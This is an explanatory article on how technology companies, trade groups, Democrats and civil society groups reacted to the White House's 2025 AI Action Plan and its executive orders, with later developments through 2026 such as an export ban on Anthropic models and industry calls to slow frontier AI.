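# Reactions to America's AI Action Plan from industry, Democrats and civil society

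## What the Action Plan proposed and why it divided opinion

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is a 28-page policy document on how the federal government should help the United States win what it describes as a race for global dominance in artificial intelligence. President Donald Trump's administration published it on 23 July 2025, and he signed three executive orders on AI the same day. Good Morning America (2025) put the number of recommended federal actions at over 90. Technology companies and trade groups praised the plan. Many Democrats in Congress and many civil rights, labor, consumer and environmental groups criticised it, and more than 90 organisations backed a competing statement, the People's AI Action Plan.

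Trump asked for the plan three days into his second term. His executive order of 23 January, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave three advisers 180 days to write a plan for doing so. The holders of those three posts signed the finished text: Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); David Sacks, the president's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the national security adviser. Trump also told the advisers to identify actions taken by agencies under President Joe Biden's AI order of October 2023 that obstructed the new policy, so that the agencies could suspend or rescind them. He had revoked Biden's order itself on his first day back in office.

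The Action Plan is a set of recommendations, not a law, and agencies can follow them only by using powers they already hold, such as changing a rule or the terms of a grant. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described the plan as advisory, with no direct authority over what the government does, whereas the three executive orders bind federal agencies within the limits of the president's own powers. *The AI Action Plan* (2025), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, called the plan an executive-led strategy with minimal reliance on Congress. Much of the praise and criticism in July 2025 was therefore about actions no agency had yet taken.

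### The public comments

Companies and advocacy groups had told the administration what they wanted months earlier. On 6 February, OSTP used the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) to invite anyone to submit up to 15 pages by 15 March on what the plan should contain. The suggested topics ranged from chips and energy to privacy, intellectual property and risk, but OSTP had already decided that the plan should keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies.

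The White House (2025) published more than 10,000 comments in April. The IAPP found that about 755 came from companies, nonprofits, state and local governments, professional associations and academics. The rest came from individuals, nearly all of whom worried about developers infringing copyright when they train AI models. The organisations disagreed about regulation. Some wanted the government to put innovation first, while others wanted federal guardrails. Common requests were AI education and retraining, more electricity and data centers, and closer work between government and industry. Many organisations also wanted to keep or build on the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to handling the harms AI can cause. It comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes voluntary AI standards.

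The White House took up most of these requests but left out three subjects that the IAPP counted among the organisations' most common priorities: guidance on copyright, a national privacy law, and guardrails on high-risk uses of AI. Trump argued in his speech introducing the plan that copyright enforcement should not go so far as to hold back innovation, but the plan itself does not mention copyright. Only a few organisations had made opposition to "woke" AI a priority in their comments, but the White House made it a prominent one. The IAPP reported trends and did not give a count for each request, so its analysis does not show how large a majority, if any, supported each one. The analysis does explain why a company that had asked for power lines and a group that had asked for a privacy law could react so differently to the same 28-page plan.

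### The moratorium and the 99 to 1 vote

Three weeks before the plan was published, the Senate rejected the state AI law moratorium, a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws that the House had passed as part of the year's main tax and spending bill. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) described the moratorium as the top priority for large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. It was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Duffy, in *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium*, reported for CNN that it would have stopped states from enforcing many existing and proposed laws, including those on sexually explicit and political deepfakes. Some technology leaders wanted a single federal law instead of a patchwork of state laws. An opponent quoted by The Markup (2025)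 said states had to stay free to act as long as there was no strong federal standard.

According to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, Senate rules keep provisions that are not mainly about the budget out of a bill of this kind. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban so that states wanting additional federal broadband money would have to pause their AI laws. Legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed him. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who feared for state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy, first agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exemptions, then abandoned the deal and offered an amendment to remove the whole provision. The amendment passed at 4:24 in the morning on 1 July, according to the floor log of the U.S. Senate (2025). Only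 Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it.

The 99-1 vote makes the senators look more united than they were. With only one vote against, Cruz must have voted to remove his own provision. Axios (2025) reported that Republicans had rather specific objections. They valued AI laws their states already had or did not want to put popular internet grants at risk. Accounts also differed on how much money was at stake. The Markup wrote of $500 million in new federal funding, while Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that the wording held the whole $42 billion broadband programme hostage. A senator could reject this bargain and still want national rules, as Cantwell did when she welcomed the result as a chance to write a federal framework.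 Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working for preemption.

Kratsios and Sacks had both supported the moratorium, and Bloomberg Government counted its defeat as a loss for both Silicon Valley and the White House officials who pushed it. Twenty-two days later, they signed a plan that included a new way of using federal money to discourage state AI laws.

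### What the plan recommended

The White House divided the plan into three "pillars". The first, innovation, covers regulation, research, workers and the government's own use of AI. The second, infrastructure, covers data centers, chip factories and the electricity grid. The third, international diplomacy and security, covers exports, export controls and the testing of powerful models for security risks.

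In the plan's section on innovation, the White House wrote that AI-related federal funding should not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds", but that Washington should leave states free to pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". The proposed action is milder than the principle. Within existing law, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending, would work with agencies that have discretionary AI money so that they "consider a state's AI regulatory climate" and limit funding where state rules "may hinder the effectiveness of that funding or award".

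This funding condition is not strictly preemption, because a state can keep its law if it accepts the risk of losing money. But it still puts pressure on states not to regulate AI, and the law firm Latham & Watkins noted its resemblance to the moratorium. The strength of that pressure would depend on terms that the White House left open. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, pointed out in *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan* that the plan does not explain which laws count as burdensome and which as prudent. The IAPP could not tell whether the condition would apply to any existing funding programme and thought it might serve mainly as a warning to state legislators. Trump went further in December 2025 with an executive order that directs agencies to challenge state AI laws in court.

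The White House also wants the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, to evaluate whether state AI laws interfere with its work under the Communications Act of 1934. If the FCC found that they did, the administration would have an argument for preempting them without a vote in Congress.

The White House recommended a review of all investigations that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began under the previous administration, to ensure that none advances "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC enforces consumer protection and competition law. The review would also cover all of its final orders, consent decrees (settlements that a court can enforce) and injunctions, and the government would seek to modify or set aside any that unduly burden AI innovation. The law firm Latham & Watkins pointed to "Operation AI Comply",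 an FTC campaign from September 2024 against companies that used AI to deceive consumers or made false claims about the AI in their products. The White House named no case to reopen. Reopening one would take time, and the IAPP described the process as complex and subject to the courts.

The Action Plan calls for NIST to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" from its Risk Management Framework. The framework is voluntary, so the revision wouldn't change any company's legal duties, but it would change the list of harms that companies and agencies consult when they assess a system. The White House also wants agencies to buy large language models, the systems behind chatbots, only from developers who keep them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias".

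**Open-weight models** are models whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. The White House argued that startups can build on them without depending on one supplier, that businesses and governments can use them without sending sensitive data to an outside company, and that academics need them for rigorous experiments. It also wanted American open models to become the world's standard before foreign ones do. It recommended helping indirectly, by improving researchers' and startups' access to computing power and holding meetings to encourage small businesses to adopt open models. Developers still decide whether to release their models' weights.

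**Workers.** The plan's introduction describes AI as complementing Americans' work and "not replacing it", but the recommended actions anticipate a good deal of replacement. The Department of Labor would pay for rapid retraining of people who lose jobs to AI and set up a research hub to study AI's effects on the labor market. The Treasury would clarify that employers can often reimburse AI training tax-free, and federal statisticians would track job creation, displacement and wages. None of these actions limits how employers may use AI.

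The White House said environmental permitting made it "almost impossible" to build AI infrastructure at the necessary speed. It recommended new categorical exclusions under the National Environmental Policy Act, which let agencies skip detailed environmental studies for types of projects that normally have no significant effect. It also proposed "streamlining or reducing" rules under the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and the law on cleaning up toxic sites, and opening federal land to data centers and their power plants. To supply electricity, it wanted to keep existing plants from closing early and connect sources that operators can turn on when needed. That passage names geothermal, fission and fusion, but not wind or solar. In the plan's introduction, the White House promises to keep rejecting "radical climate dogma".

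America's AI Action Plan combines deregulation with measures on AI safety and security. It acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, and recommends a research programme on interpretability (understanding a model's inner workings) and control. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of NIST, would evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It would do so "in partnership with frontier AI developers", but the plan does not recommend requiring developers to submit their models or to withhold any that perform badly. The firmest safety requirement applies to institutions with federal research funding, which could order synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers.

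**Export controls** are the US limits on selling advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The White House recommended exploring location checks built into the chips, so that officials could tell if one reached a country of concern. It also recommended more monitoring of places where smugglers might divert chips, new controls on the component systems inside chipmaking machines, and tariffs or other pressure on allies that sell what the United States will not. It did not say which AI chips American companies should be free to sell to China.

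### The three executive orders

Unlike the plan, which makes recommendations, the orders give instructions. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), the order on political bias, requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Trump cited a model that had changed the race or sex of popes and Founding Fathers in the images it generated. The only "ideological dogma" he named was diversity, equity and inclusion, which he defined broadly enough to include the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic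 racism.

The order gave OMB 120 days to write guidance. New contracts would then have to include the two principles, and a vendor that broke them and did not fix the problem would pay the cost of shutting down its system. Companies can, however, meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. OMB also has to allow for technical limits and make exceptions for national security systems as appropriate. Trump wrote that the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market. But the government is the technology industry's biggest buyer, as Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) pointed out, and a company that wants its business now has to consider the administration's views when deciding what its models may produce.

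*Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), a White House order, put much of the plan's permitting advice into effect. It applies to AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and to the power equipment, chips and other components they depend on. A project qualifies for faster treatment if, for example, its sponsor commits at least $500 million or it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand; cabinet secretaries can designate others. Trump directed agencies to find or create exclusions from environmental review and to offer sites on federal land, including military bases. The order also goes beyond permitting by requiring the Commerce Department to start a financial support program, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. Agencies are to presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not by itself bring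 the project under federal environmental review.

Trump's export order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a programme for selling American AI abroad in complete packages of chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications. Groups of companies propose a package and name the countries they want to sell to. The groups that the department selects get priority access to federal loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance. Every proposal must comply with US export controls, which the same department enforces, so Commerce has to find foreign buyers for American AI chips while keeping those chips out of countries of concern.

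## Support and reservations from technology companies and business groups

Companies and business groups praised the Action Plan within hours. The next day, the White House published *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan*, a collection of statements from 52 companies, trade associations, think tanks and advocacy groups, plus a line from Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Most of the statements are a few sentences long, and together they give a fairly complete account of the supporters' case for the plan.

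### The case for the plan

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, supported the plan because of "a fierce competition with China for AI leadership". He said the economy and national security both depend on who wins, so the United States should "keep our foot on the gas". The American Edge Project, an advocacy group, pointed out that China has had a national AI plan since 2017 and has backed it with state investment. TechNet, a trade group led by Linda Moore, welcomed the White House's priority on countering Chinese influence. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, an association of online businesses, cited Europe as a warning instead, saying the European Union lacks a serious technology sector because it is so ready to regulate. None of the 52 named an AI product that an American rule had delayed.

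Chevron's chief executive, Mike Wirth, argued that AI needs reliable energy and that faster permitting would help supply it. The AI developer Anthropic said that if the United States cannot generate enough electricity, developers may have to build abroad, where foreign adversaries could more easily get hold of sensitive technology. Large investments by other technology companies also depend on construction. Meta said it was putting hundreds of billions of dollars into American infrastructure, and Micron, which makes memory chips, said it was investing $200 billion in manufacturing and research.

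Neil Bradley of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) wanted relief from "conflicting state-level laws and activist-driven overreach". Collin McCune of the venture capital firm a16z told Axios that 50 different sets of rules would hurt startups most, because larger competitors have more money to spend on compliance. The plan only partly addresses this complaint because it doesn't replace state laws with a national one, so companies operating nationwide would still have to track legislation in every state. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, urged state lawmakers to use the plan as a blueprint for removing AI rules "even in red states", which had also been passing them.

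Supporters expected the government to help sell American AI abroad and to buy more of it at home. Jason Oxman of the Information Technology Industry Council praised the plan to export the "full stack", from chips to applications. Victoria Espinel, who runs the Business Software Alliance (BSA), welcomed procurement changes that would make it easier for agencies to buy commercial AI. BSA's statement, *White House AI Action Plan Helps Further AI Adoption* (2025), focused on adoption. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military and other agencies, wrote that the administration had "written the source code for the next American century". The Defense Department was already a customer of the leading developers, having awarded AI contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI that same month, according to the *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025).

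Arvind Krishna of IBM highlighted "open innovation" and a supportive regulatory environment. Elon Musk's xAI called the announcement a step toward removing regulatory barriers and "enabling even faster innovation".

### Who endorsed it and what they stood to gain

The organisations in the White House release had different interests in the plan, and many of them do not develop AI.

| Kind of organisation | Examples | What the plan offered them |
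|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Meta, xAI, Anthropic, IBM | Fewer rules, more electricity, federal customers |
| Chip companies | Micron, Arm | Demand from new data centers, help with exports |
| Data center and network companies | QTS, Lumen, USTelecom | Faster permits for buildings and fiber |
| Energy and mining interests | Chevron, GE Vernova, National Mining Association | New demand for fuel and equipment, protection for existing power plants |
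| Business software companies | Salesforce, Workday, Box | Sales to agencies and wider use of AI at work |
| General business groups | U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Business Roundtable, National Association of Manufacturers | Lighter regulation, trained workers |
| Think tanks and advocacy groups | Heritage Foundation, Americans for Prosperity, Center for Data Innovation | Policies close to their own |

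Energy groups were the most direct. The Oil and Gas Workers Association wrote "Demand = Drilling" and "Drilling = Jobs". Rich Nolan of the National Mining Association saw the plan's protection of existing power plants as recognition that coal is essential to American AI. The National Association of Realtors hoped the White House would apply the same approach to housing permits. American Beverage, a soft drink industry group, also sent its congratulations.

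The release is good evidence that business support was broad, but the total of 52 makes that support look more uniform than it was. Amazon's statement, for example, does not mention the plan. The company said it supported "consistent standards" and would keep working with state and federal governments. The oil and gas workers praised Trump's data center order, and Huang praised Trump himself. The White House also shortened some statements. *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Iyer, 2025) includes a second paragraph from the Center for Data Innovation that the White House left out. In it, the center warned that Americans would support the effort only if they saw tangible improvements such as lower energy bills and better healthcare.

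Microsoft, OpenAI and Google do not appear in the White House release. Microsoft's chief lobbyist, Fred Humphries, separately praised the plan for speeding up infrastructure and helping students and workers gain skills. The company had another reason to like the plan, which called for a review of FTC investigations begun under Biden. The review would cover a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft, including its AI operations and its relationship with OpenAI. Insurance Journal's *Trump’s AI Plan Urges Lighter Touch by FTC in Win for Microsoft* (2025) quotes John Lopatka, an antitrust professor, as saying the review was "bound to benefit Microsoft". Microsoft declined to comment on that provision. Yael Ossowski of the Consumer Choice Center, a group that had welcomed the FTC review in the White House release, agreed that it would help Microsoft but said it was "not a blank check".

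OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote on LinkedIn that the plan would "fuel growth, opportunity, and innovation for everyone, everywhere", according to an article excerpted by the AI Now Institute. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) welcomed the administration's goal of writing a plan, but it dates from March, before the plan existed, so it is not an endorsement of the final version.

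### Anthropic's statement and the H20 chip

The White House release quoted the opening praise and closing paragraphs of Anthropic's statement, with an ellipsis between them. In the full version, Anthropic followed the praise immediately with a reservation, saying it believed that "strict export controls and AI development transparency standards" were still crucial next steps. The omitted text also included a good deal of approval, including for research on understanding and controlling AI models. The White House kept a closing reference to "maintaining strong export controls" but left out Anthropic's view that the administration was failing to maintain them.

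The disagreement was about the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The administration had recently reversed course and decided to let Nvidia sell it there. Anthropic objected that these sales would make up for a shortage China could not yet fix itself. Reasoning models give better answers when they can use more computing power on a single task, and this is limited by memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. The Chinese manufacturer Huawei made chips with more raw computing power than the H20, but no Chinese chip matched the H20's bandwidth, and Huawei was struggling to produce enough of its own chips.

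The usual argument for selling American chips to China is that Chinese companies then have less reason to develop their own. Anthropic replied that exports would not divert the Chinese Communist Party from its pursuit of self-reliance. It also argued that controls on the H20 were consistent with the Action Plan, in which the White House called denying advanced computing power to adversaries a matter of national security. The *AI Policy Newsletter* reported much debate within the administration over how far to prioritise exports, and the plan did not settle it. The argument was still going on in December 2026, when members of the House committees on foreign affairs and on China questioned Huang in private. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) listed Nvidia and chips among the subjects on which lawmakers had promised oversight.

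Anthropic "would have liked to see the report do more" on transparency, and wanted leading developers to report publicly on their safety tests and how they assess catastrophic risks. It shared the administration's dislike of a patchwork of state laws and preferred a single national standard. But unlike most of the industry groups, it wanted states to remain free to protect their citizens against powerful AI systems if the federal government failed to act.

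### Neutral models and reversible orders

No company quoted in the White House release mentioned the plan's demand for ideologically neutral models. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association with hundreds of members, addressed it elsewhere, praising many parts of the plan but objecting to the Woke AI order. Its representative Peter Leroe-Muñoz told Axios that "politics are infecting the discussion around the technical aspects" and that the ambiguous language would not help anyone comply. His practical concern, separate from the legal case against the order, is that a company cannot easily design a product to a standard it cannot interpret. A capable model also cannot avoid every contested subject. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the think tank Center for a New American Security, gave the example of a model that advises on future weather trends, which has to draw on some understanding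 of climate science.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, liked the plan but warned, in a statement collected by Iyer, that a future administration could easily undo many of Trump's orders and other executive actions. He wanted Congress to act, and Americans for Prosperity also asked Congress to write the policies into law. The risk of reversal matters most to companies building power plants and data centers, which take years to finish and may open under a different president.

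### The order against Anthropic's models

The administration changed direction less than a year later. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic, which had released the models three days earlier, shut off access for all customers to ensure it complied, according to DW. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

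Officials cited a cybersecurity risk for the Anthropic ban. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the government had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable, Anthropic had refused, and officials then used the only regulatory tool they had (Nolan, 2026, *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*). Trump had signed an order that month letting developers voluntarily submit their most advanced models for security vetting for up to a month before release, Newsday reported. Weeks after the ban, officials also pressed OpenAI to limit early access to its GPT-5.6 models to government-vetted partners. Both restrictions had eased by the second week of July.

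The ban conflicted with the export policy that companies had praised. At a summit in India in February, Michael Kratsios had presented American AI as a way for allies to achieve "real AI sovereignty" (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Four months later, customers in those countries lost access to two leading American models overnight. Kerry, acting commerce secretary under President Barack Obama, wrote in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) that the administration had "set fire to its own strategy". He compared the episode to Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about American surveillance, which damaged European trust in American technology companies for years. Some 46 countries were already funding about 135 AI projects of their own, and Kerry expected the ban to strengthen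 these efforts.

Others in the industry were more supportive. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, said he felt "good" about the ban and thought Europe had misread a response to a real security problem as a hostile act. Smith also defended the decision to act, and said the aim had been to take the model away from everyone, not just foreigners. But he accepted that the ban had damaged confidence, and said foreign customers "will not buy what we have to sell" unless they can rely on the supply. Neither Kerry nor Nolan reported a lost contract, so it is unclear how much the ban cost American exporters. Smith's larger complaint was that the United States now had "regulation without transparent or complete rules", which companies could not plan around. A year earlier, Microsoft had praised the plan for getting the country ready for AI.

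### AI companies ask for limits

During 2026 several leading developers went further than Smith and asked for binding rules. In July 2025 Anthropic had wanted transparency requirements and chip controls. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that these were not enough. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that in July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the government for tools to slow AI down if necessary. On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The supporters included Musk, whose company xAI had welcomed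 "even faster innovation" in July 2025.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for companies building the most advanced models. They would have to:

- assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents;
- submit their models to testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, with the government able to block a release or further training;
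- give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees;
- wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, so that AI does not begin improving itself without human involvement;
- accept limits on how quickly capabilities advance across the industry.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the wait might last 60 to 90 days. Amodei still opposes a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. According to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, he would respond to Chinese competition by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment and cutting off China's remote access to data centers. In 2025, Kaplan had cited the same competition as a reason to go faster. Amodei thinks strong export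 controls would give American companies enough of a lead to slow down safely.

David Sacks, who had signed the Action Plan and now co-chaired the president's science and technology council, called the proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. He wrote that testing and evaluation are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. McCune had made a similar argument about state laws in 2025. How well the argument applies to these proposals depends on which companies a law would cover. Amodei proposed rules for frontier developers. A law with a high enough threshold would exempt a small company's custom model, while a low threshold would create the problem Sacks described. VandeHei and Allen noted the opposite worry, that exempting small models would also exempt systems that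 anyone can download and alter.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was suspicious of Anthropic for a different reason. He wanted regulation, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. However, Anthropic has voluntarily delayed the training of its next model from November to January, and it now waits 14 days before letting a new model do research on improving AI. Amodei does not think voluntary steps like these are enough, because a single company that doesn't take them could put the public at risk.

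*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", which is hard to reconcile with what other companies said the same day. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a proposed global agreement to keep humans in control. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation". These companies agreed that limits were needed, but they did not all endorse Amodei's particular law.

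The trade groups have changed their positions less, judging by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). In July 2025 it praised the plan for removing barriers to infrastructure and exports. In late November 2026 its president, Matt Schruers, was still arguing for one national set of AI rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), even though technology companies had lost on that issue in the Senate and in Connecticut. By then Congress was considering a federal minimum standard, or "floor", that states could exceed, so companies would still face different rules in different states. On 1 December CCIA (2026) published a report on the year's growth in state AI regulation and the bipartisan interest behind it. From January it will have to make its case to a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers.

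## Civil society critics and the People's AI Action Plan

On 22 July 2025, a day before the White House published America's AI Action Plan, more than 90 organisations launched the People's AI Action Plan as a "direct counter-weight" to Trump's AI agenda. According to Common Dreams (2025), Politico had already reported that the White House would cut environmental requirements for data centers, and the trade publication Nextgov/FCW had described the three executive orders.

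### What the coalition published

The People's AI Action Plan is a mission statement of a few paragraphs and does not list government actions. Its signatories ask for AI policy that delivers "public well-being, shared prosperity, a sustainable future, and security for all". They want good jobs, safe online spaces for children, affordable clean energy and relief from technology monopolies. Their most specific demand is that teachers, workers, healthcare providers, parents and the communities most affected by AI should determine where institutions use it, and should be able to rule out some uses entirely.

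In its launch announcement, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of AI companies, left the "concrete pathways" to the signatories' own work, and the coalition's website collected their reports and campaigns. The lack of specifics made the statement easy for groups with very different priorities to sign, but hard to compare directly with the White House's 90-odd recommendations. A reader cannot tell from the statement whether the coalition would, for example, ban police facial recognition or only require audits of it.

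AI Now helped lead the effort. The signatories included the consumer group Public Citizen, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Friends of the Earth and the racial justice organisation Color Of Change. The unions that signed included the Service Employees International Union, the American Federation of Teachers and the Writers Guild of America East. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, a church media ministry and a legal aid society in Delaware also signed.

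Counts of the signatories vary. AI Now announced "90+" but listed 88 names. The list was incomplete, since it omits New America's Open Technology Institute, which had joined by launch day according to New America's *OTI Joins Organizations in Signing onto the People's AI Action Plan* (2025). It also omits National Nurses United, whose president spoke for the plan in AI Now's announcement. Three days later, Kerr's *The real winners from Trump's 'AI action plan'* (2025) counted more than 100 groups. Civic Tech Field Guide's *People's AI Action Plan* (2025), a directory entry last changed in March 2026, gives "130+". The counts probably differ because organisations kept signing.

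### One signatory's proposals

The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, contributed a roadmap for competition policy that it had written with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Demands a People’s AI Action Plan* summarises four proposals:

- **Mergers and partnerships.** Regulators would block deals that strengthen dominant companies' control of AI and break up existing exclusive agreements. The FTC's investigation of Microsoft, which the Action Plan put under review, covered a partnership of this general kind, between Microsoft and OpenAI.
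- **Separation.** A company that dominates one layer of the industry, such as cloud computing, could face limits on owning businesses in other layers. It would then have less opportunity to favour its own AI models over those of its cloud customers.
- **Access.** Dominant companies would have to offer computing power and other essential resources to competitors without discriminating between them.
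- **Switching.** Cloud and AI companies would have to let customers take their data elsewhere and make their services work with those of competitors.

The White House hoped that open models would make startups less dependent on a single supplier, whereas Open Markets wants to change what suppliers are allowed to do. Antitrust agencies could try to make some of these changes under existing law, but a general duty to share computing power would probably need an act of Congress.

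### Did the industry write the plan?

AI Now's directors, Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak, said in the launch announcement that "Big Tech interests" had written the White House plan. Kak also told reporters that the plan's defenders would answer questions about jobs, pollution and children with "But what about China?", according to an excerpt in AI Now Institute's *Trump’s AI Action Plan to Mix Tech Industry Wishlist*. Meta and several trade groups made that argument within days.

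Critics pointed to the industry's access and money. Kerr reported that the chief executives of Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Apple had donated to Trump's inauguration fund, and that a podcast hosted by David Sacks helped stage the event where Trump presented the plan. The most widely quoted lobbying figures came from Issue One, a political reform group that works with both parties. *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes*, Minkin's analysis for the group, found that eight companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, or about $320,000 for each day Congress was in session.

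| Company | Lobbying, first half of 2025 | Change from first half of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $13.8 million | up 1.5% |
| Alphabet | $7.8 million | up 7% |
| ByteDance | $5.4 million | down 11% |
| Microsoft | $5.2 million | up 2% |
| Nvidia | $1.6 million | up 388% |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | up 44% |
| Snap | $580,000 | down 9% |
| X | $340,000 | down 9% |

These sums cover all federal lobbying, so they do not show how much was spent on influencing the Action Plan. ByteDance, which accounted for 15% of the total, had another pressing reason to lobby because a law required it to sell TikTok. The large increases at Nvidia and OpenAI more strongly suggest lobbying on the plan, although both started from a low base.

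Issue One later calculated that the eight companies spent $71 million in 2025. Its *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* reports that a larger group of 11 companies and their main trade associations spent $41 million in the first half of 2026, up from $38 million a year earlier. These totals are a poor measure of pressure for deregulation alone, since Anthropic spent a record $1.97 million between April and June 2026, more than OpenAI or Nvidia, while its chief executive was asking for binding rules.

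A comparison of what companies requested with what they received is better evidence. The Partnership for AI Infrastructure, a technology industry coalition, had asked OSTP for federal investment in AI computing, more public-private partnerships and efforts to keep AI experts in government. In a letter printed in *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), the Senate Commerce Committee's record of a September 2025 hearing, it said the final plan had "incorporated these concepts". Other requests failed. The largest companies wanted the moratorium on state AI laws but got a milder condition on state funding. The plan gave AI developers nothing on copyright. Anthropic did not get the transparency standards or stricter chip controls it wanted, and a Silicon Valley business group objected to the Woke AI order.

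Some of these disappointments are weak evidence. The White House could not have imposed the moratorium without Congress. Still, the administration seems to have agreed with the industry about regulation and energy and had its own aims, rather than simply copied its requests. The coalition has a stronger complaint about what the plan omits. Many of the organisations that commented in March had asked for a national privacy law and guardrails on high-risk uses, and the White House included neither.

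### Discrimination and surveillance

Color Of Change (2025) argued that the plan would speed up harms that Black Americans already suffer from algorithms, police surveillance and data center pollution. It wanted Congress to require audits for bias, community consent for technology infrastructure and penalties for discriminatory AI. The White House was instead telling NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to AI risks.

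Portia Allen-Kyle, the group's interim director, used two statistics without giving sources. One was that AI lending algorithms "reject 80% of qualified Black applicants". This is probably a misreading of an investigation described in The Markup's *Markup Investigation Cited by Officials in Announcing New Mortgage Discrimination Enforcement* (2021). The investigation found that mortgage lenders were 80 percent *more likely* to deny Black applicants than similar White ones. If a lender turned down 10 of every 100 White applicants, it would turn down 18 of every 100 similar Black applicants, not 80. The finding was also about lenders' decisions, not specifically about AI. The Markup held 17 factors constant, including income and debt, but the industry objected that it had left out credit scores.

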